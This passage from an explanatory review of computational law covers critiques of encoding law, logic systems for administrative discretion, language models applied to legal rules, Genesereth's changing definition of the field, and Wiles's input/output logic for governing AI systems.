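Diver accepts some uses of code, such as drafters using logic to find contradictions in a bill or references to sections that do not exist. Parliament still passes text, which courts can interpret as before. The Home Office officials discussed this use with Sergot and colleagues in 1984.

Diver also worries that governments will come to prefer policies that are easy to encode. Danish policy already calls for simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever possible, so that computers can process more cases with less human discretion. Genesereth hoped that regulators would move in this direction, but Diver fears that they will neglect whatever is hard to encode.

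In *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Jason Morris (2020) answers much of this criticism by making a more modest claim, that a program represents an interpretation of the law and not its correct meaning. A lawyer's letter of advice does the same, and people don't object that the lawyer is taking over the court's job.

Such a program can be useful without having any authority. Morris encoded part of Canadian copyright law and had the computer generate many possible situations. It found three that would lead to the result the Supreme Court of Canada reached in a 2007 case involving Kraft, and one of them matched the facts of that case. A drafter could use the same method to find an unwanted result before anyone goes to court.

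Diver considers the same argument, as made by other supporters of encoding, and accepts that a program contains only an interpretation. But a claimant whose application the computer refuses may not realise that anyone interpreted the law, whereas a client who doubts a lawyer's letter can ask a second lawyer. Morris's reply therefore works well for software that advises people who know its limits, and poorly for software that pays or withholds money.

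For that second kind, *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024) proposes designing systems on the assumption that any encoding may be wrong. People could appeal an automated decision, and courts could overrule it within the system. This would meet much of Diver's objection, but Sileno offers a conceptual proposal, not a working system.

### Representing discretion in logic

Where the law gives an official a choice, a program may still be able to work out which options are lawful. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) tried this with s(LAW), the system with two kinds of "not", using Madrid's rules for allocating places in state-funded secondary schools.

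An applicant must meet a common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and a specific one, such as having a sibling at the school or living in its district. Two provisions leave room for judgement. The district requirement does not apply in a case of force majeure, meaning abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances beyond a person's control, which the rules do not list. Each school may also add its own criterion.

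When the rules leave a point open, s(LAW) builds alternative models, each a set of conclusions consistent with the rules. In one model there is force majeure, and in another there is no evidence of it. The program treats a school's own criterion the same way, provided the criterion serves the procedure's purpose and is not unlawful. Arias and colleagues tested the program on six sample pupils, all applying from ordinary schools to a bilingual section that normally requires an English certificate.

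| Pupil | Deciding point | Place? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meets every requirement | Yes |
| 2 | Has no English certificate | No |
| 3 | Lives outside the district | Yes, assuming force majeure |
| 4 | Evidence of income support and English is missing | Yes, assuming that the pupil has both |
| 5 | Meets a school's criterion for foreign pupils | Yes, if the school applies it |
| 6 | Meets a school's criterion for one ethnic group | No, because the criterion discriminates by race |

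The program explains each answer and leaves the choice to the school or authority. Arias and colleagues note that most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation where officials have discretion. Their program still does more than the British Nationality Act program, which took the minister's decision as an input.

But s(LAW) does not derive the limits of discretion. The programmers entered as a fact that the ethnic criterion discriminates by race. The criterion for foreign pupils passes because nobody entered a similar fact about it, which is negation as failure again. A lawyer could well argue that favouring foreign pupils is also discriminatory, and the program cannot assess that argument.

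More recent systems use a language model for such judgements. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) applies this method to online hate speech. A legal expert divides a rule into its elements and assigns each one to either ordinary computation or a language model. The expert also selects the material that the model receives. When a court clarifies a vague element, such as the threshold for disturbing "public peace", the expert updates only that element's material.

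Boven and colleagues tested a similar division of labour on the Dutch bankruptcy rule. They ran three language models on ten cases, supplying up to ten earlier judgments from a collection of 846. Combined with the rule-based program, the models reached the court's verdict in six or seven cases, and supplying more judgments made no clear difference. The models did worst on whether the parties knew or should have known that creditors would lose out, with a best score of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means no false positives and no omissions. Ten cases are very few, and most came from a journal that selects legally interesting ones, so the models might do better on routine cases.

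In one case, a model wrote that a 2005 transaction fell within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The rule-based program compared the dates and correctly rejected the claim. In another case, Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same 2014 judgment for opposite conclusions about whether a payment had harmed the creditors. The court reached the same conclusion as GPT-5.5, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible.

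Heydari and Leowald propose a more modest role for the machine in such disputes. Their design would prove that the answer to a filing deadline question follows from the encoded rules, but for an open-textured question it would check only that the argument covers every step the law requires and that each step follows from the last. This check could expose a brief that omits one of the rights it has to weigh. However, the arguments from Gemini and GPT-5.5 might both pass, and a court would still have to choose between them.

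## How the term was used after 2005

In 2005 Love and Genesereth limited computational law to electronically mediated actions such as online orders. By 2015 Genesereth had dropped this limit, and his *The Cop in the Backseat* defines computational law as the branch of legal informatics "concerned with the automation of legal analysis". The term had come to refer to a whole field instead of an approach to one kind of problem, with online commerce as one of its applications.

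Stanford's publication record dates the essay to 2015, and Genesereth presented it at a conference that May. But the reference list of *AI and Legal Argumentation* (2020) dates it to 2009. If a 2009 version had the same wording, the definition widened within four years of the original paper.

In *What Is Computational Law?* (2021), a post for Stanford Law School, Genesereth changed "legal analysis" to "legal reasoning". The field's main focus was now compliance management, the building and deploying of systems that assess, facilitate or enforce compliance with rules. These rules included contract terms and company policies, as in 2005, and also the rules of games. The systems were distinctive because they could apply rules to a case without further help from a human legal expert.

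The wider 2021 definition includes much older work, such as the British Nationality Act program. That program would not have met the 2005 definition, because it deals with events such as births, which do not take place through computer systems. Genesereth traces the idea back at least to the 1970s, and *The Legacy of Hammurabi* names Kowalski, Sergot and Rissland among the field's pioneers.

The condition about legal experts is also easier to meet than it sounds. A refund program qualifies even if it leaves the question of reasonable care to the buyer of the kettle, because the buyer is not a legal expert.

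Genesereth concentrated on compliance for a practical reason. Judges and legislators have to adapt rules to new cases and weigh what different people want, and he wrote in December 2021 that no adequate technology for this existed yet. A compliance program only has to apply the rules as they stand. Genesereth compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly wrong but good enough for almost everything people do. The comparison is too generous, because physicists know at what speeds and scales Newton's laws fail, but someone using a compliance program usually can't tell whether a court would depart from the written rule in their case.

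### Advice before people act

Genesereth's standard example of a working system is TurboTax, which millions of Americans use each year to prepare their tax returns. They enter their figures, and the program computes the tax, fills in the forms and can point to the relevant parts of the tax code. But people open TurboTax only when they already know they have a legal task. Genesereth saw more potential in building legal reasoning into software that people use for other purposes, so that they learn what the law says before they act.

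The essay's title refers to a friendly policeman in the back seat of a car, who tells the driver the speed limit, whether a U-turn is legal and where to park. A computer in the dashboard could do the same. Genesereth imagines a business traveller in an unfamiliar state who doesn't know whether drivers may use a phone there and later wants to send wine to an aunt in Virginia. In another example, a walker in the woods of Maine photographs an attractive flower. A plant app identifies it as a type of orchid, and a legal app warns the walker not to pick it.

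These examples extend the 2005 argument from online orders to the physical world, where sensors supply the facts instead of an order form. To give advice about a U-turn, a program needs the car's position, the time, a map of local restrictions and the state's traffic rules. The car can supply the first two automatically. The orchid example is harder, because the plant app has to classify the flower before any rule can be applied to it. If it mistakes a protected orchid for a common flower, the legal app will apply the rules correctly but still conclude that the walker may pick it.

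The policeman in the essay only gives advice, whereas the 2021 definition also covers enforcement. In *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth suggests that we might be willing to overlook speeding by a husband who is driving his pregnant wife to hospital. The husband could ignore a dashboard warning, but a car that enforced the limit would prevent him from speeding unless lawmakers had already written an exception for him, and Genesereth accepts that they cannot anticipate every such case. Diver's objection to code that applies its programmer's interpretation immediately is therefore much stronger against enforcement than against advice.

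### Building plans and contracts

Project CALC was an early attempt to embed law in this way. Directed by Harry Surden, it was one of the first projects at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. According to Genesereth, architects usually submit their plans to a municipality, wait for weeks, find out what is wrong and start again. Rules differ so much between municipalities that no architect can know them all. CALC was meant to check the plans inside the design software while the architect was still drawing.

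Building design suits this approach well. A drawing made in design software already records the width of each corridor, so a rule that sets a minimum width is grounded in the 2005 sense. The CALC project examined how far a computer could represent building laws and connect them to architects' software, and whether this would help architects comply. It also proposed principles for choosing and writing laws that suit computers. The team never finished the project because it lacked funds, so CALC shows little about whether the idea would have worked in an architect's office.

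A later prototype, Portico, had a similar aim. Developers at Symbium designed it to help architects and homeowners comply with planning and building codes. When Portico rejects a design, it can show that the building's shadow line exceeds the permitted one and explain how it arrived at each line. Genesereth points out that a logic program can give such explanations with little extra work, because it can display the rules and facts that led to its answer, as the earlier British Nationality Act program did.

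Other Stanford researchers worked on contracts. *Toward Machine-Understandable Contracts*, by Agarwal, Xu and Moghtader, presents a language based on logic programming that describes a contract as a series of states. In each state, the parties may take certain actions, which lead to the next state. The paper introduces the language with the rules of tic-tac-toe, which makes the inclusion of games in Genesereth's definition less surprising.

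One of their prototypes deals with companies that want data about schoolchildren. American law requires such a company to contract with the school district, and several privacy statutes restrict what the contract may allow. The user selects the data, the intended use and the legal ground for sharing. In one example, the user relies on an exemption for school officials, and the program rejects the contract because the company is not under the district's direct control. If the user chooses parental consent instead, the contract becomes valid. A company with contracts in many districts can also ask which data it may pass to a third party, and the program searches all its contracts for the answer.

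The translation is again the weak point. "Direct control" is vague, and the program treats a company as under the district's direct control if it can amend the contract's terms with consent. A lawyer might also want to know who decides how long the company keeps the data. Agarwal and colleagues let users edit the rules and see how the result changes, which at least makes this interpretation visible.

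### Who cites the 2005 paper

In 2022, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly quoted the account in "Computational Law" of building a legal system on computational logic. Several other writers have cited Genesereth's later texts instead. *The Cop in the Backseat*, for example, appears in the reference lists of *AI and Legal Argumentation* and *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), which combines language models with expert systems.

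Bench-Capon and colleagues left the 2005 paper out of their 2012 history of AI and law in 50 papers. Their only choice from the Bologna conference was Hachey and Grover's paper on summarising legal texts. The omission is weak evidence that the field ignored Love and Genesereth, because the contributors chose papers that had mattered to them personally. They also left out the Bologna paper by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, even though Atkinson and Bench-Capon helped write the history.

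The term has since spread to work that Love and Genesereth excluded. *Research Study on Computational Law* (McBride and Diver, 2023), a draft for COHUBICOL, covers both "code-driven" technology, which applies rules that people wrote as code, and "data-driven" technology, such as machine learning.

Küçük and Can (2025), in *Computational Law: Datasets, Benchmarks, and Ontologies*, start from a definition closer to the original. It comes from a 2022 textbook by Genesereth and Vinay Chaudhri, which describes the field as concerned with representing rules and regulations "in computable form". But they add that much work in the field involves processing, generating or understanding legal documents, and most of their survey covers collections of text. One contains about 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases, from which a program can learn to predict charges and prison terms. Another contains 510 contracts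 with 13,101 labelled clauses. The survey also describes LegalBench, which tests language models on 162 legal reasoning tasks.

Much of this fails Genesereth's test that a system should provide answers and not just documents. A program that predicts a prison term gives an answer, but it learns the answer from past cases instead of deriving it from a rule. Hachey and Grover's work on summaries, which was very different from Love and Genesereth's in 2005, would fit in the 2025 survey.

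The survey's section on ontologies is much closer to the 2005 paper. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, so it can give data the explicit meaning that Love and Genesereth wanted. For example, PrOnto describes the concepts in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. These include types of data, the purposes for using it, and violations. Küçük and Can report that PrOnto's developers intended it for automatic legal reasoning and compliance checking.

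### Contracts for machines

The DAPRECO knowledge base adds rules that refer to the concepts in the PrOnto ontology. It contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define legal categories. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, James Wiles of the Wolfram Institute implements the core of the logic behind DAPRECO and applies it to AI systems whose reasoning people cannot fully inspect. Wiles argues that people can govern such a system without understanding how it thinks, by stating what it must, may and must not do and then checking whether it complied. Wiles takes the definition of computational law from Genesereth's 2021 post and does not list the 2005 paper in the references.

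The logic, called input/output logic, represents a rule as a pair (*a*, *x*), in which *a* is a condition and *x* is what follows from it. The pair is neither true nor false, so it suits commands such as "close the door", which aren't true or false either.

To chain such pairs, Wiles uses a rule that keeps the two duties together. Suppose that you should exercise daily, and that if you exercise daily, you should eat plenty. This rule gives the conclusion that you should exercise daily *and* eat plenty, whereas simple chaining gives the conclusion that you should eat plenty, even if you never exercise. In symbols, from (*a*, *x*) and (*a* ∧ *x*, *y*) Wiles's rule derives (*a*, *x* ∧ *y*) and not (*a*, *y*), where ∧ means "and".

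The program can also treat an event as an object, so that one statement can record that Alice gave Bob a book and another that she did so voluntarily. But it cannot rank conflicting rules, which the program by Grosof and colleagues could do in 1999. It also cannot determine what someone should do after breaking a rule. In Wiles's example, a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. The program cannot determine whether an owner who has a dog should build the fence.

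Wiles then tested whether GPT-4 could translate English sentences into this logic, using the version of the model from January 2024:

| Sentence, in short | What the resulting code did |
|---|---|
| People who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room | Told everyone to leave, including a person who wore a tie and was not blond |
| Every man must run | Worked, but assumed that anyone it received as input was a man |
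| If a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must write it down | Gave the secretary this duty even when the other person was not a manager |
| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

Wiles accepted all four translations and noticed the errors in the first, third and fourth only while preparing the 2026 paper. The first looked correct because three of its four test cases were people who should leave. In the third, GPT-4 had written in a comment that the secretary should have no duty in that case. The output contradicted the comment, but GPT-4 did not point this out and Wiles missed it.

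Four sentences from a single session cannot establish an error rate, and newer models are much better than GPT-4. The kind of error matters more. A programmer will find out if code calls a function that does not exist, because the code fails, but nobody may notice if it runs smoothly and imposes a duty on the wrong person. The traffic-rule translations that Zin and colleagues tested in 2026 show that the problem has not gone away. Wiles recommends that models draft the rules and people verify them with test cases, and warns that people must check the test cases too.

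The paper's main example is Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog whose contract with its owner is also part of its program. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or its manufacturer receives a poor rating. It must stay within 200 metres of the home, and it may use its taser. Wiles ran the rules on five situations, and they gave the intended results. For example, Fluffy has a duty to stop a person 80 metres from the home at night, but not a person 150 metres away, and it breaks the contract if it is 250 metres from the home.

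This test is weaker than it looks. Wiles typed in the distances and the time of day, so Fluffy did not have to perceive anything. The contract permits the taser unconditionally, but the code permits it only if an unspecified condition is true. The code also leaves out the poor rating. It consists of ordinary if-then-else commands that do not use the input/output pairs, so the example shows very little about the logic Wiles had implemented.

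Wiles acknowledges that stating a rule does not make a robot obey it, and suggests enforcing rules on machines by controlling their electricity, computing power and access to data. Wiles also notes that "stop a person" could mean warning, blocking or tackling them. A driver can ask the policeman in the back seat what he means, or ignore him, but Fluffy's programmers would have to choose one of the three meanings before Fluffy encountered an intruder.
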